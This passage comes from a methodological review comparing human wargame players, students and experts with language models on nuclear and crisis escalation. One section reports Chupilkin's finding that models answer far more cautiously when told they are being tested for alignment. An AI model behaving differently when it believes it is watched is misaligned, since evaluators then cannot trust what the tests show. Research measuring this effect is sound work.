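Reddie and Goldblum (2023) defend the approach in *Evidence of the unthinkable* by citing Kertzer's finding that elites and other people seldom differ much, and report only negligible differences between SIGNAL games with more expert players and those with fewer. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, acknowledge that players may not behave as real policymakers would, but argue that the alternative to wargame data is, to some extent, no data.

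The second argument defends wargames in general, which officials do play, rather than games without officials. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us* describes games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players all changed over those years, but the players used cyber operations in much the same way. Which officials took part may not have mattered much to how cyber operations were used. Since only officials played, the games can't show whether students would have done the same.

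Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider take a middle position. According to Tecott's review (2022, *Article Review 157*), they count the resemblance between elite players and real decision-makers as one of the main advantages of wargames over surveys, along with immersion, discussion between players and having to live with the consequences of one's decisions. But they treat the choice of players as one design decision among several, which should depend on the research question. They also recommend using wargames to explain why events happened rather than to predict them, and they invite other researchers to test their claims about realism.

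Tecott doubts that explanation and prediction can be separated so easily, since knowing what causes a behaviour helps predict it. That is true for predicting treatment effects, but predicting how often real leaders will escalate also requires knowing their baseline rate of escalation. Tecott also notes that even policymakers might behave differently in a game than in a crisis that threatened millions of lives. Recruiting professionals therefore removes only one of the differences between a game and a real decision.

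Some advocates of online games still consider the choice of players an open question. Reddie (2024), for example, lists "elite" versus "non-elite" play as a sampling issue in lecture slides on wargaming.

### SIGNAL and the use of nuclear weapons

SIGNAL has three players, each controlling a fictional country on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, they compete for the highest score by building infrastructure, gathering resources and losing as little territory as possible. In each round, players first place tokens where they may act and lay cards face down, which lets them threaten or bluff. They then decide which cards to use. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has only conventional forces.

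Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 games with 1,275 players, of whom 850 had nuclear weapons. The players came from a convenience sample, a social science laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon Mechanical Turk. In 209 games, the two nuclear-armed players, Green and Purple, had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they also had "tailored" weapons, such as a precise low-yield bomb that destroyed one hexagon instead of six.

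The researchers measured expertise by asking players, in a survey before the game, whether they had worked in national security and whether they knew about nuclear issues. Route Fifty's *Can data-rich war games improve decisions?* (2019) quotes Reddie as saying that the game included no psychometric or other tests. A player who had read a few articles and one who had planned nuclear operations could therefore both say they knew about nuclear issues.

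Players used nuclear weapons in most games. The published coefficients imply a rate of 73% both without tailored weapons (152 of 209 games) and with them (158 of 216). The table shows how the odds of nuclear use varied with players' expertise, adjusted for sex, age, education, politics and the type of weapons available. A figure of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

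| Outcome | Worked in national security | Reports knowledge of nuclear issues |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use in the game, for each such player | 1.08 (0.81 to 1.46) | 0.93 (0.71 to 1.22) |
| High-yield nuclear use in the game, for each such player | 1.40 (1.05 to 1.88) | 0.99 (0.75 to 1.29) |
| Player used nuclear weapons first | 1.06 (0.70 to 1.62) | 0.74 (0.53 to 1.03) |

Five of the six estimates are compatible with no difference. The exception is high-yield use, which was more common in games with more players from national security. One more such player would raise the share of games with high-yield use from 70% to about 77%. This is weak evidence that professionals are more aggressive, because six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. The estimate would also fail the correction for multiple testing that Kertzer applied in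 his meta-analysis.

Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues may have been less likely to use nuclear weapons first. The estimated fall is from about 36% of armed players to 30%, but the interval just includes no difference. Reddie and Goldblum describe these players as having expertise "in the national security field", which could mislead readers, because players who had worked in that field showed no such reduction. Women were significantly less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first, so a difference between officers and students could reflect the share of women in each group.

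The intervals are too wide to call the differences by expertise "negligible". If each additional player with a national security background changed the odds of nuclear use by the same factor, replacing three players who lack that background with three who have it could move the share of games with nuclear use from 73% to anywhere between about 59% and 89%. The size of the standard errors suggests that only about one in seven armed players had worked in national security, which would explain much of the uncertainty.

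Reddie and Goldblum also analysed nuclear use by individual players, but this adds less than the number of observations suggests. Their estimates imply that 73% of the 850 armed players used nuclear weapons, which is exactly the share of games in which anyone did. Either both armed players used them in all of those games, or the researchers recorded the outcome of the game for both players. In both cases, the 850 observations are the 425 games counted twice, so they can't be used to tell which of two opponents was more willing to use nuclear weapons. The estimates for first use can be used for this, because only one player in each of those games used them first.

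These results don't fully answer Oberholtzer and colleagues. Reddie and Goldblum take "elites" in this debate to mean current or former senior policymakers, and someone can work in national security without ever being one. Very few players were over 50, so the sample probably included few people at the end of a long government career. SIGNAL is also abstract, to stop players from importing real conflicts. This may keep professionals from using much of what they know about real weapons and adversaries, and give an advantage to people who are good at strategy games. A small gap between professionals and other players in SIGNAL would therefore not rule out a larger one in a more realistic game.

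### The same weapons in a game and a survey

SIGNAL's comparisons by expertise are of outcome levels, which correspond to B2 in Kertzer's equation. SIGNAL randomly assigned the presence of tailored weapons, but none of the models in the article includes an interaction between expertise and this treatment, so SIGNAL has not yet provided an estimate of B3.

Reddie and Goldblum also tested whether the treatment had the same effect in a survey. They asked 208 respondents to read about a crisis involving a rival's new military base, a cyber attack and a nuclear threat, and to say what they would advise their leader to do. Respondents could recommend any number of actions. Based on the coefficients in the researchers' table, the share who recommended nuclear use rose from 33% without tailored weapons to 64% with them. In the game, the treatment changed the share of games with nuclear use by less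 than half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

The survey effect may be larger because respondents could freely add another option to a list, while players in SIGNAL had to pay for each card they prepared and could face retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents who ranked nuclear use as their top recommendation, the shares were about 9% and 15%, and the difference was not significant.

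So students' responses to a vignette may not predict how officials would play a game, even if both groups respond to vignettes in the same way. The paired experiments in Kertzer's meta-analysis mostly compare groups within one format and can't reveal this problem. To isolate differences between the players, researchers would have to put both groups through the same game.

Booth and Reddie's newer game, Tantalus, might suit such a comparison. Players choose an action, then see any threats that other players have made, and can change their minds before acting. The game therefore separately records how often people plan to attack and how often a threat stops them. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, nuclear threats changed players' plans more often than cyber threats did. Threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyber attack as a conventional one, although players threatened each other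 less often when they faced a possible cyber attack.

Students might plan more attacks than officers but respond to threats in the same way, or the reverse. Booth and Reddie report no comparison of this kind. The responses to threats are also not strictly treatment effects, because other players decided when to make threats, rather than the researchers assigning them at random.

### The International Crisis Wargame

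Schneider and colleagues had much more experienced players. They ran their game twelve times over two years, with 580 people in 115 teams. Of the players, 56% described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years of experience, 26% were in mid-career, and 18% were students or new to their jobs. About 16% said they had technical or policy expertise in nuclear matters, and 15% said the same of cyber operations. As in SIGNAL, players reported their own expertise.

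The mix of players varied widely between sites. The games in Norway and Argentina followed Naval War College alumni events, and most of the players were naval officers. Graduate students in international relations and business took part at Tufts University and MIT. At Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the American nuclear weapons programme, the players were technical nuclear experts and people early in their nuclear policy careers. An online version attracted people with all levels of experience, including a former head of state.

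The researchers randomly assigned teams to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit, which would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. Others learned that Other State had such an exploit against them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither.

In the first scenario, no team chose a nuclear attack, although 33% put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, Other State had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike, and 81% of teams chose an alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. The table shows how these choices varied with the cyber treatment.

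| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

With about 29 teams in each condition, the difference in alerts could easily be due to chance. The difference in nuclear use is much less likely to be due to chance, even though it comes from only nine or ten teams.

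Schneider and colleagues report no comparison between experts and other players, and recommend one for future research. They mention that nuclear and cyber experts, ordinary citizens and students were all among the players who used the exploit, but this does not show that experts used it as often as others did.

Comparing teams within each site would be more informative than comparing sites, because naval officers in Norway and graduate students at MIT differ in nationality, age and much else besides their profession. Schneider and colleagues assigned players to teams at random, so some teams will have had three nuclear experts and others none. If teams with more experts chose an alert more often than other teams at the same site, the random assignment would rule out the possibility that more aggressive teams had attracted more experts, although the difference could still be a composition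 effect.

The result would be imprecise. Even if half the teams had been mostly experts and half mostly non-experts, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about ±17 percentage points for alerts in the first scenario and about ±11 points for nuclear use in the second, which is more than the overall rate of nuclear use (9%).

Smaller games are even less likely to detect a difference, though they can still show how players reason. Reddie and Goldblum mention several earlier experimental games on nuclear, cyber and drone warfare, all played only a few times, including those in Jensen and Valeriano's *Cyber escalation dynamics* (2019).

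### Comparing one game with another

Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games, while only 9% of teams in the International Crisis Wargame did so, and only in the more violent scenario. Almost everything else about the games differed besides the players, so this gap is not good evidence that online workers and other volunteers are far more willing than professionals to start a nuclear war.

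SIGNAL players acted alone, for points, over five rounds, and their cards included nuclear weapons. They also knew which round would be the last, when nobody could retaliate. Without the final round, the share of games with nuclear use falls from 73% to 63%. In the International Crisis Wargame, players had to persuade their teammates, wrote a single plan for each scenario, and faced no opponent who could provoke them further. Nuclear use was also measured differently in the two games. A SIGNAL game counts if either of two armed players used a nuclear weapon, whereas the International Crisis Wargame figure is for a single side.

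SIGNAL's own data also make it unlikely that the players explain most of the gap. Even at the bottom of the range given above, a game with three players from national security would have about a 59% chance of nuclear use. Senior policymakers might behave differently from these players, but the difference would have to be very large to lower that chance to 9%.

A similar contrast appeared in some of the first political-military games. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, describes two sets of games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their games, while its social scientists showed restraint in theirs. The two groups differed in training, which might explain the contrast, but the social scientists had also designed a much more realistic game that engaged the players' emotions.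 Emery considers this realism the key difference. Because each group played its own game, the results can't separate the influence of the players from that of the design. To separate them, RAND would have needed each group to play the other's game too.

### What student players can be used for

Students are well suited to testing whether a game's instructions are clear, whether players notice the treatment and whether the rules reward unintended behaviour, as they may when players know which round is last. They can also help test whether teams play differently in separate rooms. Schneider and colleagues saw no difference in outcomes between teams in separate rooms and those at separate tables in one room.

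Students are less useful for testing whether professionals will find a scenario believable. The cyber exploit in the International Crisis Wargame could stop a country from launching nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues chose such a powerful weapon deliberately, but they concede that it is unlikely to exist unless a country has a highly centralised command system with few backups. An officer who knows how such systems work may discount a description that a student would accept, which would make the treatment weaker for the officer.

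Students are therefore a better guide to some treatment effects than to others. Druckman and Kam's defence of student samples is strongest when players can understand the treatment, such as a change in the score for holding territory, from the game's own materials. It is weaker when the effect depends on things few students know about, such as real weapons, chains of command or a particular adversary.

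A researcher could run most games with students and repeat some with professionals to see whether the effects match, but playing in teams means this requires many more participants. Suppose 250 professionals and 250 students play in teams of five, half the teams in each group receive the treatment, and each team makes one yes-or-no decision, with teams evenly split between the two answers. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the professionals' and students' treatment effects would be about 39 percentage points. If the same 500 people answered individually in a vignette experiment, it would be about 18 points. For many treatments, researchers using the game could therefore detect only a gap large enough that they might have noticed it without a formal test.

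The same 100 teams would give a more manageable margin of error, about 20 points, for a difference in levels. Neither SIGNAL nor the International Crisis Wargame compares students with senior officials in this way, so neither can show whether student teams choose a nuclear strike more or less often than teams of officials would.

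## The human comparison groups in language-model studies

Most researchers who have tested language models on crises did not give the same crisis to people. Lamparth and colleagues did give their crisis to national security experts, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* compares models with students. Other recent studies compare models with one another, with records of past crises or with theories about how leaders behave. Those comparisons can't show whether a model escalates more than a particular group of people would.

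### Experts in a Taiwan Strait crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues had 214 people play a wargame in 48 teams and had language models simulate teams playing the same game. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The results are therefore out of date for current models, but later papers still cite them as evidence of how models compare with people.

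Each team played senior American officials who advise the president, such as the deputy secretary of defense. In the scenario, set in 2026, boats of the Chinese maritime militia crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and fire on one of its helicopters, hurting nobody. The president asks whether to switch on a new AI defence system that can select targets and fire by itself. His priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

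In the first move, teams could choose any of seven orders, from holding fire at all costs to firing on nearby Chinese vessels. The researchers randomly varied how accurately the system had assessed threats in tests (70–85% or 95–99%) and how well its crew had trained.

In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of what a team recommended in the first, and it had killed Chinese fishermen. Teams then read either that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or that it was calling for calm. They could choose any of 14 responses, which included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an invasion, but not the use of nuclear weapons.

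Lamparth and colleagues told each model to simulate a team of six people and to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. They described the players' backgrounds using survey answers from the first 107 human players, and usually had the model write a discussion of about 1,050 words before each decision. They ran 80 games with each version of the instructions. The comparison therefore tests how well a model predicts experts' choices. A model could match the experts exactly even if its own advice to a president would have been far more aggressive.

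### Where the models and the experts differed

A model matched the experts on an action if the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the two chose it. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10, and GPT-4o, the newest model, on 9. Some of these matches may have occurred only because 48 human teams were too few to reveal a difference.

Counting matches also gives an invasion and a change in intelligence gathering equal weight. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI system pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three models increased defence production more often than the experts did, but their other differences from the experts varied. GPT-3.5 favoured calling up reserves or starting a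 draft, GPT-4 favoured domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models could escalate by using the new weapon but also avoided a first strike, and that the second move had no clear pattern. Later summaries are less precise. Kenneth Payne writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were "significantly more aggressive", but the abstract by Lamparth and colleagues uses "significantly" only for the effect of changing the scenario.

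The researchers also calculated an aggressiveness score, the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, adjusted for the total number of actions. They describe their classification of the actions as subjective. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. The other twelve options count equally as aggressive, so gathering foreign intelligence or preserving the status quo counts as much as an invasion. A team that chose diplomacy, foreign intelligence and information operations would therefore score higher than one that chose diplomacy, economic incentives and an invasion.

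Even on this measure, the result depended on the model and its instructions. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out a discussion before deciding, their choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts' choices, so without the discussion they must have been less aggressive than the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion grew longer. The discussions were unrealistic because each character spoke about once and rarely disagreed with the others.

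Among teams that de-escalated in the first move, 65% of the human expert teams acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The experts' figure could be anywhere from 50% to 78%, so the gap with GPT-4 may be due to chance, but the gaps with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o probably are not. After an aggressive first move, at least 94% of teams in every group acted aggressively again.

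These are all comparisons of levels. For treatment effects, Lamparth and colleagues report only whether each change in the scenario had a significant effect. China's behaviour affected the experts' choices, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the training also affected GPT-3.5's choices. This supports the loose claim that the models reacted as the experts did, but not the strict claim that the effects were similar in size.

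The researchers ran some simulations without the president's three priorities, but every human team received them. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. Nobody knows how the experts would have played without the priorities. Some experts might also have fired sooner after reading that American lives came first.

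### Who counted as an expert

The 214 "national security experts" had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, so the sample probably mixes practitioners with scholars who have never worked in security. Players came from many countries, but the researchers acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective.

Players answered questions about their expertise, age, gender and education, but neither the article nor its appendices compare the choices of officers, officials and academics. Lamparth and colleagues published their data without details that would compromise the players' privacy, so other researchers may not be able to make the comparison either. If officers were more willing than academics to use the new weapon, for example, the experts' average would depend on how many of each agreed to play.

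The results changed as the sample grew. The version of *Human vs. Machine* published at a conference in 2024 had 107 participants in 21 teams. In that version, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8, compared with 16 and 10 in the later version. A larger sample makes real differences easier to detect, so one would expect fewer matches in the later version. The new players may have behaved differently, or some of the early differences may have arisen by chance.

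The larger human sample may not be the whole explanation, because the models' results also changed. In the conference version, the weapon's accuracy affected the choices of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in the later version it affected neither. The researchers also changed their overall conclusion, first writing that the models were more prone than humans to escalate in the first move, and later that the models used the new weapon more but avoided a first strike.

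### Students as the comparison group

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* compares six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students on American MBA programmes. These students had probably worked for a few years, so they would be closer in age to professionals than most undergraduates are. They took part in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group played one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from three to six options each.

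In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Choosing at random among three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the models may have predicted the students' second-round choices no better than chance.

The researchers suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops, but the study's design allows for simpler explanations. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. Under the instructions, each model had to give its choices for both rounds in a single answer, apparently without those results. The wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, also had only one round. It accounted for 18 of the 63 choices in the first round and none of the 45 in the second,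 so overall agreement would have fallen even if agreement within each of the other simulations had stayed the same.

It's also hard to judge whether 54% is high or low, because apparently only one group of students played each country or organisation (the 63 first-round choices imply 21 groups). A second group playing the United States might have agreed with the first only half the time, in which case Gemini would have done as well as another group of students.

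To measure escalation, the researchers scored each action's severity on a six-level scale from low to extreme. Severity rose from the first round to the second for all six models. The students also escalated, ending up in the middle of the range. The researchers tested the rise for each model but report no test of whether any model's choices were more severe than the students', so the study doesn't show that the models escalate more than students.

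The article describes the humans inconsistently. The researchers found that the models agreed slightly more with one another than with the students, and they suggest from this that the models partly diverge from "expert judgment". However, the judgments were made by students, whose instructors were the experts in this study and wrote the options.

### Telling a model to act as an expert

Because professionals are scarce, a researcher might instead tell a model to answer as an officer would. Lamparth and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing the simulated players' backgrounds, including their profession, age and gender. The changes made no significant difference to any action for any of the three models. The researchers also found no significant difference when they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath.

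The result for ordinary backgrounds is ambiguous, because real officers and academics may also have played this game in much the same way, and there is no breakdown of the human results to check. The result for pacifists and sociopaths is harder to defend. If each description produced the usual 80 games, the researchers could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points on a single action. But teams of strict pacifists and sociopaths should differ by much more than that, at least on whether to open fire.

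If a researcher asked models like these for the views of officers and then of students, the answers would be much the same. A simulated paired experiment would therefore find no gap between the groups, whether or not a real one exists. This would be most misleading when comparing officers with students, where Kertzer found especially large gaps in treatment effects.

It isn't clear how far this applies to newer models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* casts each model as an experienced geopolitical intelligence analyst at a think tank, but has no condition without that description, so its effect is unknown. The models were also compared with students, so a model could have disagreed with them because it was successfully imitating an analyst.

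Another approach is to give the model expert knowledge. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation, drawn from a review for military planners, lowered the average escalation score by 8%. Telling the model instead to write down de-escalation strategies before acting lowered it by 57%. Researchers who wanted the model to resemble military officers would still need to know how restrained officers are.

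Newer models respond to some changes of role. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise different nuclear-armed states in otherwise identical crises. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In a sample of responses for China, a quarter mentioned the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

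But a state's nuclear policy is public and widely discussed, whereas much less has been written about how a colonel's choices in a crisis differ from a student's. A model could therefore play North Korea plausibly and still play a colonel poorly. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the tests of players' backgrounds on current models and compare the answers with those of real officers and students, which none of these newer studies does.

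### One sentence about alignment testing

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) shows how much a small change in wording can affect current models' answers. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios set the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each to low or high, giving 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times with and ten times without the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

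The sentence lowered average willingness by 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20), from 20.72 to 7.29. Willingness fell in all 20 models, by between 5.41 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 26.77 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, where it fell almost to zero).

Chupilkin's study had no human participants, but it suggests that including or omitting the sentence could reverse a comparison between models and people. If officers rated the same 32 scenarios and averaged 15, the models' willingness to start a war would be about 6 points higher than the officers' without the sentence and about 8 points lower with it.

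The sentence also changed the treatment effects. Raising the probability of success from low to high increased willingness by 1.14 standard deviations without the sentence and by 0.79 with it. The effect of domestic support fell by half, from 0.60 to 0.30. The effect of civilian deaths barely changed relative to the spread of the scores, but it became the largest influence for 12 of the 20 models because the others weakened. Without the sentence, the probability of success was the largest influence for 17 models.

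It is safer to test both the models and the people with and without the sentence saying that their values are being tested. Most surveys don't tell people this, but leaving the sentence out may not make the comparison fair, because people in an experiment know that researchers are studying them and may want to look humane anyway. Running both versions would also show whether the sentence makes people more cautious.

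Chupilkin's result is compatible with the finding about pacifists and sociopaths, because his sentence was about the models themselves, while Lamparth and colleagues used much older models and described characters for them to simulate. But his result does make it risky to assume that current models would ignore such descriptions.

### History and theory in place of measured people

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). No people played, so there is no human rate for comparison.

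Payne instead compares the models' behaviour with theories of strategy, such as Thomas Schelling's work on threats and commitment and Robert Jervis's on how leaders misread one another. This can show that a model's reasoning resembles a theory, but not that the model reasons as leaders do, partly because models may well have learned the theories from their training data. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

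Payne also reports that no model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Leaders sometimes back down, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, but one case is not enough to estimate how often professionals would do so in Payne's game.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* uses history more systematically, by matching its eight possible actions to categories in the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a scholarly record of past crises. Real leaders with real stakes made the decisions in that dataset, but none of them faced the study's crisis over Greenland. In Kertzer's terms, both X and Z differ, so any gap between the leaders' choices and the models' could come from the situation rather than from the decision-maker.

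In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, people wrote and checked the questions but did not answer them. Two specialists with doctorates in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, and military officers judged a subset of them to be valid. The phrase "expert-written" could mislead readers into thinking that the models were compared with experts, but Jensen and colleagues state that they had no human baseline. They explain that because experts can disagree sharply, a baseline would have required answers from a wide range of people, which they recommend collecting in future.

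An expert baseline would also help in judging the models' consistency. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. Officers might change their answers just as often if asked the same question five times, although they would probably remember their earlier answers.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. Most of the other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Touchent suggests a cultural explanation, that Japanese text carries associations with the suffering caused by the atomic bombs, and points to Japanese words for bomb survivors and damaged objects that have no English equivalent.

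The explanation is plausible, but the study had no human respondents, so it doesn't show that Japanese speakers would be more restrained. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning bilingual people to read the scenario in Japanese or English. Comparing Japanese and American people would not isolate the effect of language, because the groups also differ in nationality and education.

A human baseline would also help readers interpret the high launch rates. Touchent's instructions describe a board game in which launching guarantees victory, and they mention no civilians, so people might launch often too. In SIGNAL, where human players also competed to win, someone used nuclear weapons in 73% of games.

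Elbaum and Panter compare their model only with itself. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33, and instructing it to consider de-escalation cut the score to 2.76. They argue that reductions this large make calls to restrict models in national security premature. But a score of 2.76 could still be higher than a team of officers would get, or so low that the model would fail to respond to a real attack.

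The table separates people who did the same task as the models from the other comparisons that researchers used.

| Study | Models | People measured on the same task | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 | 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, in 48 teams | Experts' choices |
| *LLMs as Strategic Actors* | 6 | Groups of MBA students (108 choices) | Students' choices |
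| *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* | 8 | None | Recorded actions in disputes, 1945–2015 |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | 3 | None | Theories of strategy and Cold War history |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | None | Other models, roles and wordings |
| Touchent | 9 | None | The same models in other languages |
| Chupilkin | 20 | None | The same models without the extra sentence |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 | None | The same model with default settings |
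| *CFPD-Benchmark* | 7 | None | Other models |

None of these studies measured a public sample, but more evidence on the public exists outside foreign policy. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and asked it to predict their reactions to the experiments' messages. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but Bickley warns that simulated respondents are not a direct substitute for people.

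The warning applies more strongly to decisions about war. As with Kertzer's surveys, a strong correlation doesn't show that the effect sizes are right. A model could also predict how the public reacts to a message but be wrong about how officers would respond to an attack.

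## Choosing the comparison group for a claim about a model

A language model might advise an official, stand in for citizens in a survey or replay an old experiment. Each use implies a different claim about how the model resembles people. Researchers should therefore choose the human comparison group based on the claim rather than on who is easiest to recruit.

### Matching the group to the claim

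Researchers who claim that a model could replace or advise officials need to compare it with professionals who do the job in question. For nuclear weapons, models are more likely to advise officials than replace them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options those people receive.

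Comparing a model's choices with officials' choices only partly tests the model as an adviser, because an official may reject bad advice or accept it too readily. A more direct test would give officials a crisis scenario, let a randomly chosen half consult the model, and compare the two halves' decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend research on whether models' tendencies alter decisions. Students would be a risky substitute here too, since they may be easier to persuade than experienced officials.

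To support a claim that a model reflects citizens' values, researchers should compare it with a representative sample of the public in a named country at a known date. Professionals can't speak for citizens. Kertzer and colleagues found that American elites misjudge the public's views on foreign policy. Online workers are also a poor substitute unless researchers check that they resemble the population.

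To test whether a model reproduces a published result, researchers need people like the original participants. If the result came from American undergraduates, the comparison group should also be American undergraduates, even though officers know more about war. Researchers should also recruit new participants and alter the scenario slightly, because the model may have learned the published answers from its training data.

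Some studies make a claim about one group but measure another. *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, for example, refers to expert judgment but measures MBA students. The students' choices would better support a narrower claim, such as that a model could play a missing country in the same classroom exercise.

Other claims about "humans" involve no measured group. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, gave GPT-4o mini 640 descriptions of a possible military intervention. The costs of war affected its answers more when domestic support and the chance of victory were high. He contrasts this with "common wisdom" that humans pay less attention to costs when they have support at home. Because the common wisdom is about how people respond to changes in a situation, researchers could test it by giving people the same descriptions. They would first have to decide whether it concerns voters or leaders.

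### Which professionals count

"Professionals" is too broad, because officers, diplomats and legislators make different decisions. The first move in *Human vs. Machine* concerns the rules for using a weapon at sea, which is closest to the work of naval officers. The second concerns the national response, which a president would normally also discuss with diplomats and intelligence officials. Legislators would seldom make either decision, although they may vote on a war or its funding.

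If professions differ, the mix of experts can change the result. Suppose 60% of officers and 30% of security scholars would open fire. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 45% would open fire, while in one with four officers for every scholar, 54% would. A model that opened fire in 50% of runs would be more aggressive than the first sample and less aggressive than the second, although both studies could truthfully describe their participants as national security experts.

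People within one profession may also differ. Horowitz and Stam (2012) argue that leaders' military backgrounds affect how they judge the usefulness of force. In their 2014 article from this research, leaders who had served in the armed forces but had not seen combat were among the most likely to start military disputes. The study covered heads of state and government, so the pattern may not hold for serving officers. It is still a reason to record more than whether a participant has "military experience", since that category combines combat veterans with people who never saw combat.

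None of the language-model studies compares officers with diplomats or legislators on the same crisis. Until one does, a result from one of these professions is weak evidence about the others.

### Describing officials and judging them

Officials' choices are evidence of what officials do, which may differ from what they should do. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb and invade Cuba, not knowing that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons. A model that recommended a blockade would have disagreed with the country's most senior officers, but few people would now consider that a fault in the model.

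Matching the public does not guarantee restraint either. A model that matched most of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey experiment would have recommended a nuclear strike on an Iranian city.

Lamparth and colleagues designed their wargame so that no choice, including inaction, was best. Its results can therefore show that a model was more aggressive than their experts, but not that it was wrong. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* likewise treats agreement with the students as similarity, not as a sign of good strategy. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about differences in their models' advice to different states, noting that calling such a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point.

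To judge a decision, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on what any group would choose. Dill and Schubiger distinguish three kinds of reasoning about the use of force. Instrumental reasoning concerns military effectiveness, moral reasoning concerns minimising violations of individual rights, and legal reasoning concerns complying with international law. They use these to study Americans' attitudes, but each could serve as a standard. Lawyers could decide in advance which options in a scenario would be unlawful, and researchers could then count how often officers, students and models choose one. Since an unlawful attack may still be militarily effective, researchers would have to say which standard they were applying.

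A gap between a model and experienced officials is still worth investigating without such a standard, because the officials may know of a danger that the scenario's writers overlooked.

A match in levels can also hide a difference in consistency. If half the officers in a sample would fire, the group's level is 50%, even if every officer is certain of the answer. A model that fires in half its runs has the same level, but an official who consulted it twice could get opposite advice. Jensen and colleagues found such reversals in 24% of escalation prompts across their eight models, with a nuclear option in some of the five runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

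### How the verdict can flip

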